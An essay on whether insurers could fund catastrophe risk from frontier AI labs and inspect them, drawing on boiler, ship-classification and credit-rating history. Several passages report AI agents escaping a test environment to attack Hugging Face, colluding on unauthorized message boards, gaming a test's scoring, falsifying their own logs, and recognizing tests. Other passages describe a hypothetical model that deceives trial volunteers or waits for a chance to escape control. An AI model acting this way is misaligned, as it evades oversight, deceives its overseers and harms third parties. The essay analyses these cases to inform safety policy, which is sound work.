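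Many insurers could be in a similar position with AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that researchers at RAND, a research institute, read the documents American insurers file with state regulators and concluded that most insurers had not said whether they covered AI losses. An AI disaster could therefore lead to large claims that insurers had never priced, and insurers could then rush to exclude AI from their policies. Labs would lose their insurers' inspectors just after an accident had shown that they needed inspecting.

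Life insurers had long included epidemics in their calculations and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers, however, had not expected governments to close so many businesses for so long. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed and made them pay.

Trout concludes that insurers handle a danger reasonably well if they know it exists, even when they can't calculate its probability, but badly if they haven't thought of it. This is encouraging for AI disasters that researchers have already described, such as a large cyberattack. But insurers can also refuse to cover a danger they know about, which protects them without making anyone safer.

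### Could investors take the risk instead?

A catastrophe bond lets investors bear a risk that insurers can't. In the version Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers, investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the lab pays them a yearly return. If an AI disaster that meets the bond's definition happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage.

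Investors would want a high return for taking such an uncertain risk. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount, for a total annual return of 10% to 14%. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. According to the proposal, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 1% of a $500 billion loss.

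The bonds are also supposed to make labs safer. An independent index would rate each lab's safeguards, and labs with better ratings would pay less. In the $500 million version, each lab's share of the cover is $100 million, so improving its rate from 14% to 10% would save it $4 million a year, which is too little to influence a frontier lab. With $20 billion of bonds per lab, the same improvement would save each lab $800 million a year, but investors would have to supply $100 billion for the five labs together.

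The contract must also specify what triggers payment. Investors could wait for a court to award damages, which would be accurate but might take years. Payment could instead follow automatically from a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power. That would be faster, but the bond might pay out for an event that caused little damage, or pay nothing for a disaster that happened in some other way. Leung and colleagues say no such bonds exist yet because there is no accepted trigger.

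Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors in similar bonds for AI could lose money on the bonds and on their technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest AI was more dangerous than labs or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that somebody still has to inspect and test the labs before investors can price the bonds.

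### Government as insurer of last resort

Governments tend to pay for part of the largest disasters anyway, so Trout suggests making this role explicit and charging labs for it. In the earlier example, if private insurers covered the first $20 billion, the government's expected cost for the remaining $480 billion would be $480 million a year. Charging the lab that amount would make it take account of damage that no private insurer would cover, and the government could spend the money on safety.

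A premium for extinction risk would be a tax, as Trout acknowledges, because the government would never pay a claim. But if the tax fell when a lab adopted better safeguards, the lab would have a financial reason to reduce the risk even though nobody can insure it.

It is hard to decide how much to charge. If the true chance of the $500 billion disaster were 1 in 10,000, the fair charge would be $48 million, and if it were 1 in 100, it would be $4.8 billion. Nobody can say with confidence which is closer. Trout hopes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help, but admits they need much more work.

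A badly designed backstop could make matters worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports evidence that the American terrorism backstop, which it calls a straight subsidy, has encouraged moral hazard. Tran also questions why taxpayers should support a private technology when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines. Some supporters of AI insurance, such as Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, want it to speed up the use of AI. A backstop designed for that purpose would keep premiums low, while one designed for safety would charge dangerous labs high premiums.

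In return for promising a backstop, the government could demand stronger security or more openness from labs. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests, which no private inspector could carry out. Leung and colleagues think a backstop could cover larger losses than any other arrangement but is the least likely to come soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

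### Punishing the near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes using the courts to reach risks that insurance cannot, in the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*.

The proposal applies when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The lab would compensate for the harm and pay punitive damages, an extra sum reflecting the uninsurable risk it had taken.

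In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A court could compensate those people in the usual way. But the case would show that the system was willing to deceive people against its makers' wishes, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far greater damage.

The size of the extra payment depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, an average payment of $500 million per near miss would make the lab's expected payments equal the expected harm. If there are only ten near misses, the average payment would have to be $50 billion, which is more than Trout's ceiling for insurance and more than many labs could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses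 prove rare, governments may have to approve AI systems before release.

Punitive damages for near misses could not make a lab bear the full cost of an extinction risk, even if they were spread over 1,000 near misses. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the total loss is $80 quadrillion, and the lab would have to pay $80 trillion for each near miss. The damages could still give a lab more reason for caution than it has now.

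Courts would also have to estimate how close each case had come to disaster. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but it showed that OpenAI's agents could escape a test environment and attack another company. Experts could disagree widely about how much catastrophic risk the break-in revealed. Large penalties would give labs more reason to hide their near misses, and cyber insurers have already seen lawyers help companies hide the details of attacks.

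Weil's plan could give insurers a reason to care about catastrophes that exceed their coverage limits, because near misses would become expensive. But unpredictable penalties would also make labs harder to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that some scholars would limit or ban punitive damages for that reason.

### Do the same safeguards prevent both kinds of disaster?

Reti and Weil claim that their bonds would also reduce the risk of extinction, much as Trout expects insurance to do. This is plausible for some dangers. Better security could stop a thief from stealing a model, whether to commit ordinary fraud or to attack a power grid. Stronger isolation during tests could prevent a model both from breaking into another company and from escaping permanently.

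Other dangers have less in common with everyday failures. Teaching a chatbot to give correct refunds does nothing to stop a terrorist from using the same model to design a virus. Weil describes a harder case, a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause few small accidents, so an insurer that judged it by past insurance claims would think it unusually safe.

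Recent experience suggests that small and large risks can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that reported AI incidents, relative to use, fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Its data are patchy, but the decline held for nearly every alternative choice of sources. Over roughly the same period, the worst harms became more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. By 2026, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

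An insurer's effect on a lab's uninsurable risk depends heavily on how much of that risk has the same causes as the lab's insurable risk. Suppose 60% does, and the insurer's demands cut that part in half. The total uninsurable risk falls by 30%. But the lab has a limited number of safety researchers, and it may move some of them from studying deceptive models to meeting the insurer's demands. If the other 40% of the risk then grew by half, the total would fall by only 10%. If less than half of the risk had shared causes, the same changes would make the worst disasters more likely. The insurer could avoid this by also requiring tests for deception and dangerous biological knowledge, though these would do little to reduce the claims it pays.

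## Could an insurer's inspectors judge a frontier lab?

To judge a frontier lab, inspectors would have to examine its models, the systems around them and the people who decide what to release. They could already check some of this well if the lab gave them access.

| What inspectors would examine | Evidence they could use | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of what a model can do and how it behaves | Test results and full transcripts of the model's work | The model itself, with its usual filters off for some tests |
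| Safeguards against misuse | Attempts to get past them, and records of what they blocked | Permission to attack the working product |
| Security of model weights | Access logs, trial break-ins and rules for staff | Visits to the lab and its data centres |
| Internal use of unreleased models | A list of the models in use, their permissions and their activity logs | Systems that the lab normally shows to no outsider |
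| Incident records | Reports of accidents and near misses, with the raw logs | A right to see them, written into the policy |
| Authority of safety staff | Records of past release decisions, especially disputed ones | Private interviews and internal documents |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Their security is probably the easiest thing to inspect, because companies already hire outsiders to check how they protect valuable data. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a framework that calls for encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored access to them within the company and guarding against disloyal staff. An inspector can check whether a lab does these things without understanding how the model works.

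Inspectors would need access to a model with its filters off to test what it can do, and with them on to test whether they work. They would also have to find out when the lab turns the filters off. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had deliberately disabled the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, from helping with hacking. An inspector who had examined only the public version would have seen filters that were off during the attack.

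Most of the agents in that attack ran on a different model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An inspection limited to products would have missed it. Labs have sometimes let outsiders examine more than their products. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the labs used them. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. The labs granted this access voluntarily and could refuse it next time.

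Incident records might have given some warning of the July attack. OpenAI researchers later said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. An inspector who knew this in June could have asked how well OpenAI kept its agents apart. But the incident records would not have mentioned the message boards if staff had not yet noticed them, so inspectors would also need some of the raw logs.

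The authority of safety staff is harder to measure. A head of safety may have a veto on paper but not dare to use it. Inspectors could look for occasions when safety staff asked for a delay and check how the lab responded. If they found none, the lab might be very well run, or its staff might have stopped asking, and inspectors could only find out which through candid interviews. The nuclear industry's inspectors made similar judgements about the managers at Peach Bottom, but they had inside knowledge of the industry.

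### The certificate behind today's AI agent insurance

The nearest working example of insurance-backed inspection for AI is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. It applies to AI agents, programs that can take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. In July, AIUC sent a copy, along with its *Response to Consultation*, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. That version has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

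AIUC gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorized refund. The company that runs the agent shows an auditor that the agent can use only approved payment tools and that the system limits and records its transactions. Testers then try to make the agent break those limits. If they succeed, the company fixes the fault and the testers try again. For especially sensitive payments, the company can also require a person's approval.

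According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC starts the certification process by helping the company fill any gaps in its safeguards, then tests the company's agent against realistic attacks. An outside firm audits the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC accredited. A certified company goes through a full reassessment every year, with new tests every three months.

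The results are supposed to affect whether a company can get insurance and how much it pays. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's prices would reflect how safe each system was. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced the first AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents, which answer customers' questions, sell products and make appointments. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which gave the insurers evidence for underwriting. The policy covers losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information. The announcement did not include the premium, the policy limit or the number of tests the agents failed.

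If an agent fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all 5,835 with probability (1 − *p*)^5835. This falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 1 in 1,950. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the agent fails less often than that in similar situations, but the agent could still fail about 500 times in a million conversations.

An insurer can cover the losses from 500 small mistakes if its premiums are high enough. But a failure that occurs once in a hundred million conversations would almost certainly not appear in 5,835 tests. If that failure were catastrophic, the insurer would learn very little about its largest possible loss from a perfect score.

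The certificate has weaknesses even for the agents it was designed for. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes that the company seeking the certificate chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit will cover. Documents alone may be enough to meet some safety and society requirements. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, which is a clear conflict of interest. Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that someone has tested the agent's safeguards, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

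For an insurer of frontier labs, the most important gap in AIUC-1 is in its requirements on catastrophic misuse. The standard has one requirement on cyberattacks and another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main recommended evidence is test results from the lab that developed the model. This is reasonable for a shop with a customer-service agent, since the shop cannot test for biological weapons knowledge itself. But an inspector of the lab would have to check whether those results were right.

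AIUC accepts that checking a lab and checking a business that uses the lab's model are separate jobs, and that neither can replace the other. Companies that follow AIUC-1 also test a system before they deploy it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An insurer of labs would need rules for the tests themselves, such as how to isolate the agents and when to stop a run.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a boiler

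Boilers usually weakened between visits, mostly in ways an inspector could measure, whereas an AI lab's newest model may be far more capable than the one inspectors last saw. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every 196 days, with faster growth since 2023. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At 196 days per doubling, that length grows by a factor of 2^(365/196), or about 3.6, between yearly inspections, and by almost 40% between quarterly tests. If the doubling time were four months, the yearly factor would be eight.

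Progress has also been hard to predict. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. At the time, the leading model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and the past trend suggested that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

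Inspectors would therefore have to visit after important changes instead of on a fixed schedule. AIUC suggests that a bank reassess an AI agent when it gets a new model, new tools or wider permissions, or after a serious incident. This works for a bank that updates its agent a few times a year. At a frontier lab, where researchers constantly train models and give them new tasks, the insurer would have to decide which changes were big enough to need a visit. It might choose the start of a large training run, the first internal use of a new model, and any test that gives agents access to the internet.

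Even a well-timed inspection needs tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. METR said in January that its tests contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Insurers have a similar complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes a June report on the problem by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a well-known test of scientific knowledge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a programming test. When every model gets nearly full marks, the scores cannot help an insurer decide whom to charge more.

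Harder tests would solve only part of the problem. Gallagher Re points out that benchmarks measure how well a model performs, while an insurer needs to know how it behaves when something goes wrong. Developers increasingly train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Benchmarks also don't show whether many customers' systems would fail at the same time, and they encourage developers to build models that behave alike, which makes such a failure more likely. No fixed set of tests can cover everything people might ask a model to do.

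Some models are also closed to most testers. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re said in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did evaluate Mythos, so a lab can restrict a model and still let some outsiders test it. An insurer could make the same access a condition of cover.

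Boiler inspectors also had a theory of failure, so they could calculate the stress on a worn plate and compare it with the strength of the metal. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning a model's test results into the probability of a disaster. Some failures also arise from several agents acting together. In the Hugging Face attack, agents together did things that none could have done alone, so inspectors who tested them one at a time might have found each one fairly harmless.

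Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more signs of such recognition in its newest model. Hartford's inspectors arrived without warning because staff might otherwise be on their best behaviour. The closest equivalent at a lab would be to read records of the models' ordinary work, which again requires access to internal logs.

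### What tests and investigations can already show

Some newer tests come closer to what insurers need. According to Risk & Insurance, Gallagher Re's report cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores how often a model makes things up as well as how often it is right. Thorough testing can also be cheap by an insurer's standards. Running another Artificial Analysis index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000.

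Large differences between models on such a test could affect a premium. Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year, and one invented answer in 10,000 leads to a claim of $50,000. The insurer should expect to pay $5,000 a year if the agent's model invents an answer in 1% of tasks, and $100,000 if it does so in 20%. The real gap might be smaller, since a company's everyday tasks may be easier than the test. An insurer would still have good reason to ask which model a customer used.

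Outside investigators can also work out why a failure happened, as they did within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study its agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

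The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills and were looking for ways to pass without doing the task properly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, which gave the agents assigned to them a particular reason to look for a way to cheat.

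An insurer needs this kind of explanation after an accident because it leads to specific precautions. Before the next test, an inspector could ask whether the lab had removed the impossible tasks, whether agents could reach one another, and who would notice if they did. Cyber insurers usually learn far less about their customers' accidents, and often only from a phone call with a lawyer.

The investigation also showed why a single short visit is not enough. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They noted gaps, and OpenAI gave them a much fuller set for the third visit. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

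METR acknowledges limits to its findings. Its investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made while learning to disguise their actions. The investigators saw no sign of larger falsifications but could not rule them out. An inspector who relies on an AI system's own records must consider that the system may have altered them.

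The investigators also had too much to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no evidence that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

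An insurer would have wanted answers to several questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove private information from the published report, though METR says the report mentions any other removal that was important to the conclusions. An insurer that wanted more information would have to secure the right to it before an accident.

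### Who could do the work?

Insurers are still deciding how to assess AI. An executive at Gallagher Re asked in The Royal Gazette whether they should study past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Insurers can learn little from past lawsuits about catastrophes that have not happened, so an insurer of frontier labs would need people who could stress-test the labs' systems.

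Most of the relevant experience is in the labs, a few specialist organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Insurers would have to compete with all of them for staff. METR (2026) reported in February that it was investing heavily in hiring. But there are so few frontier labs that insurers would need far fewer inspectors than Hartford's force of more than 200.

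Whether insurers could afford even a small team of inspectors depends on how much cover they sell. Suppose that 50 specialists, with the computing power they need, cost $50 million a year and inspect five labs, or $10 million per lab. If a lab bought $300 million of cover at 2% a year, its premium would be $6 million, less than the cost of the inspection. If it bought $20 billion at 1%, the premium would be $200 million and the inspection would take 5% of it, far below the half that boiler insurers spent. Small policies are the safest way for an insurer to begin, but they may not bring in enough to pay for serious inspection.

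A new insurer could instead rely on outside expertise, as American Nuclear Insurers does when it uses the findings of the government and the industry's own inspectors. AIUC already uses auditors this way. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards body, examines a company's policies and controls for AIUC's certificate. Such auditors could check who has access to model weights or whether a lab followed its own release procedure. An insurer would probably need an organization like METR to test whether a model might deceive its developers, because that takes different skills.

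Even with expert testers, the insurer would have to work out what to charge. METR could tell it that agents had escaped from a test and why, but the insurer would still have to estimate how often this might happen and what it might cost. For some dangers, the insurer could refuse to cover the lab until the lab fixed the fault, as Hartford did with doubtful boilers. It would need to be confident that the fault was serious, but it wouldn't need to know exactly how likely the fault was to cause harm.

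If every insurer borrowed the same few testers, one mistaken method could make several unsafe labs look safe at once. AIUC, which sells such assessments, warns that this could produce "correlated false confidence". Insurers could send two independent teams to each lab, but that would require twice as many specialists, who are already in high demand.

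## Would an insurer's inspectors be independent?

An auditor collects the same fee whether or not the company it approves turns out to be safe, but an insurer that approves an unsafe lab may have to pay for any accident the lab causes. Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, told VentureBeat that insurers therefore "have an incentive to tell the truth". If they exaggerate a danger, a rival will sell cheaper cover, and if they play it down, they will have to pay the claims and may go out of business.

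Relying on insurers to judge risk works well for car crashes, because an insurer that underestimates them finds out within a year or so. An insurer that underestimates catastrophes may not find out for decades, and its low prices attract customers in the meantime. Suppose five insurers honestly estimate the yearly chance that a lab will cause a disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. The lab will probably buy from the insurer with the 0.5% estimate, because it charges least. The lab's inspectors will then work for an insurer whose estimate is a third of the average, even though none of the five lied.

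### Who pays when the inspector is wrong?

An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, and it may pass some of that risk to others. Suppose it sells a lab $2 billion of cover for $40 million a year because it estimates a 1% chance of a full loss each year. Its inspectors then find a fault that raises the chance to 3%. Expected claims are now $60 million a year, so an insurer that kept all the risk would expect to lose $20 million a year and should insist on a repair.

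But suppose the insurer passes 90% of the premium and of any claim to reinsurers, which pay it a 30% commission on the premium they receive. It keeps $4 million of premium and earns $10.8 million in commission, while its share of the expected claim is $6 million. Before expenses, it still expects to make $8.8 million from a lab it knows is dangerous. The reinsurers would bear most of the loss, so they have good reason to demand the inspectors' reports, and an insurer that hid a bad report might lose its reinsurance.

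The underwriter who approves the policy has even less at stake. If the true chance of a disaster is 3% a year, an underwriter who stays for five years has an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of leaving before one happens. Until then, the policy looks profitable and may well earn the underwriter a bonus. Trout reports a suggestion that underwriters sometimes underprice slow-developing risks to win business and leave the consequences to their successors. Those consequences can take decades to appear, as they did with asbestos, where people exposed in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later.

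Logue adds that insurance contracts usually last only a year, so an insurer may ignore losses that happen after the policy ends. If a lab's security is weak, someone might steal a model this year and use it three years later, when a different insurer covers the lab.

An insurer's financial stake does not guarantee scrutiny. Trout cites research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that insurers of corporate directors and officers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct.

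The small number of labs is also a problem. If a specialist insurer got a fifth of its premiums from each of five labs, it would find it hard to ignore a lab's threat to leave, especially when rivals were cutting prices. A large general insurer could lose the same customer with little effect on its income, unless the lab also bought other policies from it. But a general insurer is less likely to employ people who understand AI.

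### What happened to ship inspectors

Ship inspectors first worked for insurers and later came to depend on shipowners. In 1760 marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to list ships and grade their condition. Shipowners disliked the grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 to form what is now Lloyd's Register, with shipowners, merchants and insurers sharing control.

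Lloyd's Register is one of several classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect them. Insurers still rely on their certificates, and many governments also let them issue the safety certificates that international treaties require. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) explains that once a shipyard has delivered a ship, the owner now pays the society for both kinds of work and becomes its "sole client". The same society usually issues both kinds of certificate, so nobody is likely to question its original judgement, and one error may affect many ships before anyone notices.

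An owner who dislikes a society's demands can also switch to another. The European Parliament calls switching societies to avoid repairs "class hopping."

On December 12, 1999, the 25-year-old tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany, spilling more than 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and polluting about 400 kilometres of coast, according to the European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reports that four classification societies had classed the ship at different times. This shows how easily its owners could have switched societies to avoid repairs, though it does not prove that they did. In edie's *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers*, a spokesperson for the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, blamed the inspections for missing the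 problem, saying that ships were getting more and more inspections but that they were all "rather cursory".

The European Commission proposed making classification societies fully liable for negligence and requiring a ship's old society to send the ship's complete history to the new one. The leading societies had already agreed among themselves to prevent class hopping, but this evidently had not satisfied lawmakers. According to the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2001), European governments accepted that year that shipowners and shipbuilders should not control the societies that inspect ships.

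In November 2002 another old tanker, the *Prestige*, got into trouble off Spain. Warships forced it out to sea, where it broke up and spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of oil (Agence France-Presse, 2005). The Commission then considered having different organisations issue the two kinds of certificate, so that each could check the other's work. It settled for tougher supervision of the societies because the societies and most governments fiercely resisted the split, and because Europe could have imposed it only on ships flying a member country's flag.

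The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) sets out the resulting rules. A society may not depend substantially on one business for its revenue, or inspect for an owner with whom it has business, personal or family links. When a ship changes society, the new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed all overdue repairs the old one demanded. The Commission assesses every society at least every two years and can fine it up to 5% of its turnover. A society that tries to insure itself against these fines loses its official recognition, presumably because the fines would then have less effect.

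Large tanker spills have since become rare in European waters. But Europe also phased out single-hull tankers and stepped up government inspections in port, so it is hard to say how much the rules on independence contributed.

The rule on changing societies would suit AI insurance well. Without it, a lab could leave an insurer that had found a serious fault and buy cover from one that hadn't heard about it. The limit on depending on one customer would be harder to apply, since any specialist in frontier labs would have only a few customers. The ban on shipowners controlling societies would, if applied to AI, rule out a mutual owned by the labs. Ruling one out would probably be a mistake, because members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, whereas a shipowner who controls a society does not pay for other owners' wrecks. Trout also points out that no single policyholder controls a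 mutual's board. The labs could still agree on a lenient standard.

Inspectors who cooperate can exclude competitors. The European Commission (2009) was concerned that the international association of ship classification societies might have shut non-members out of its technical working groups. Rules that stop customers from shopping around for a lenient inspector could help established inspectors keep out better ones.

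Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, provide more direct evidence that it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds during those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. An insurer would have a stronger reason for caution because it would have to pay claims, whereas agencies do not pay investors when a rating proves wrong. But it would face the same pressure to keep a customer who could go elsewhere.

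### Why inspectors may keep quiet

Insurers have some reason to fear being sued for a careless inspection. Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases from 41 jurisdictions. Of these, 107 involved insurance for workplace injuries and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers and other machinery. Insurers lose about as many of the boiler and machinery cases as they win.

An insurer's liability for an inspection often depends on whether anyone relied on it. Insurers therefore write into their policies that they inspect only for their own purposes and that nobody else should rely on the results. Courts disagree about whether to enforce these disclaimers. In a 1990 Kansas case, an insurer had reviewed the design of a hay baler for a manufacturer that employed no safety engineers. A man's arm was caught in the baler and had to be amputated. The court refused to enforce the disclaimer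 and held that the insurer could be liable. Such a disclaimer would defeat much of the purpose of inspecting an AI lab, because the public is supposed to be able to rely on the inspection.

Classification societies have had mixed results in court. *Specter of Class Liability* (Harrison, 2003) called liability a key issue for the societies after the *Prestige* oil spill. French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had classed the *Erika*, for its part in the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. The same year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the *Prestige*, because Spain had not shown that the society acted recklessly.

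Twenty American states have laws that appear to limit lawsuits over careless inspections. Such laws make insurers less afraid to inspect, but they also remove a reason to inspect well. Suppose a lab with $2 billion of cover causes $50 billion of damage. If victims can sue the insurer for missing the danger, the insurer could owe far more than its policy limit, so it has a strong reason either to inspect very carefully or not to inspect at all. If they can't sue, the most it can lose is $2 billion.

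Logue proposes protecting an insurer from these lawsuits only if its policy limit was adequate for the risk. No policy limit that insurers now sell would be adequate for an AI catastrophe, so lawmakers would have to set a required limit that insurers could offer. Trout notes that a law making one company responsible for an accident, as nuclear law does, can also protect that company's insurers from being sued.

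The risk of a lawsuit also affects what inspectors write down. If a lab ignored a written warning and an accident followed, victims could use the warning in court against the lab, and perhaps against the insurer for renewing the policy. Lawyers for the lab and the insurer might therefore want inspectors to give warnings by phone instead, as lawyers often want investigators to report after a cyberattack.

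Even a frank report would normally stay private. A lab would probably show inspectors its unreleased models only if they promised secrecy, with good reason, since a list of its security weaknesses would help thieves. But then the public would not know whether the insurer had found a danger, or even whether the lab had lost its insurance because of one.

### Reporting, ratings and rotation

European ship law offers a compromise on secrecy. Inspectors must keep commercially sensitive information confidential, but each classification society has to list overdue inspections and repairs on its website. It must also report them to the database that government port inspectors use, within 72 hours of the event that triggered the duty to report. No contract can stop the European Commission from seeing the information it needs to assess a society.

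An AI insurer could keep its full report private but tell a regulator about any serious fault the lab had not fixed by a deadline, and announce publicly that the repair was overdue. The lab's staff might be less open with inspectors who could report problems to a regulator, but the deadline would give the lab a chance to fix them first. For an immediate danger, such as agents escaping from a test, the insurer would have to tell the regulator at once.

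Insurers could also publish a safety rating for each lab, which would help customers and investors compare labs. But publishing ratings can lead inspectors to soften their criticism, as the nuclear industry's inspectors did when they sent their reports to every operator. If insurers also published the test results behind each rating, except those that would help an attacker, outsiders could more easily spot a rating that was too generous.

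An insurer could rotate its inspectors to stop them from growing too close to a lab. American law requires a new lead partner on a listed company's audit after five years. But rotation does not change who pays the inspectors' employer, and it loses the kind of knowledge that Hartford's inspectors gained by returning to the same boilers. The insurer could keep more of that knowledge by replacing one or two members of a team at a time.

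### Insurers, governments and nonprofits

Government inspectors and nonprofit evaluators such as METR have conflicts of their own. The table compares them with insurers.

| | Insurer | Government inspector | Nonprofit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the policy grants | What the law grants | What the lab allows |
| Power over the lab | Can raise the price or cancel the policy | Can impose fines or stop an activity, if the law provides for it | Can publish its findings, if its agreement with the lab allows |
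| Source of pay | The lab's premiums | Taxes, or fees that labs must pay | Mostly donations |
| Cost of missing a danger | Claims, up to the limit | Public criticism | A damaged reputation |
| Reason to be lenient | The lab may change insurer | Political pressure, or hope of a job at a lab | The lab may refuse access next time |

A government inspector does not lose income when a lab dislikes a report, and a lab cannot choose a different regulator without moving its business. But Logue warns that agencies tend to serve the companies they regulate when those companies are few, rich and have similar interests, while the people who need protection are scattered. Frontier AI fits this description closely. An insurer with a large enough stake could usefully check such an agency, because it would lose money if the agency overlooked a danger.

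Nonprofits have the least power over labs. METR, for example, could investigate OpenAI's agents only on terms that OpenAI accepted. It can still damage a lab's reputation by publishing its findings, which an insurer would rarely do.

Europe uses public inspectors to check private ones. Governments supervise the classification societies and also inspect ships in port, visiting the riskiest most often. They can ban persistently substandard ships, and the Commission publishes lists of persistently substandard owners, according to the European Commission's *Classification Societies*. A government that inspected a sample of labs itself could tell whether their insurers had missed anything serious.

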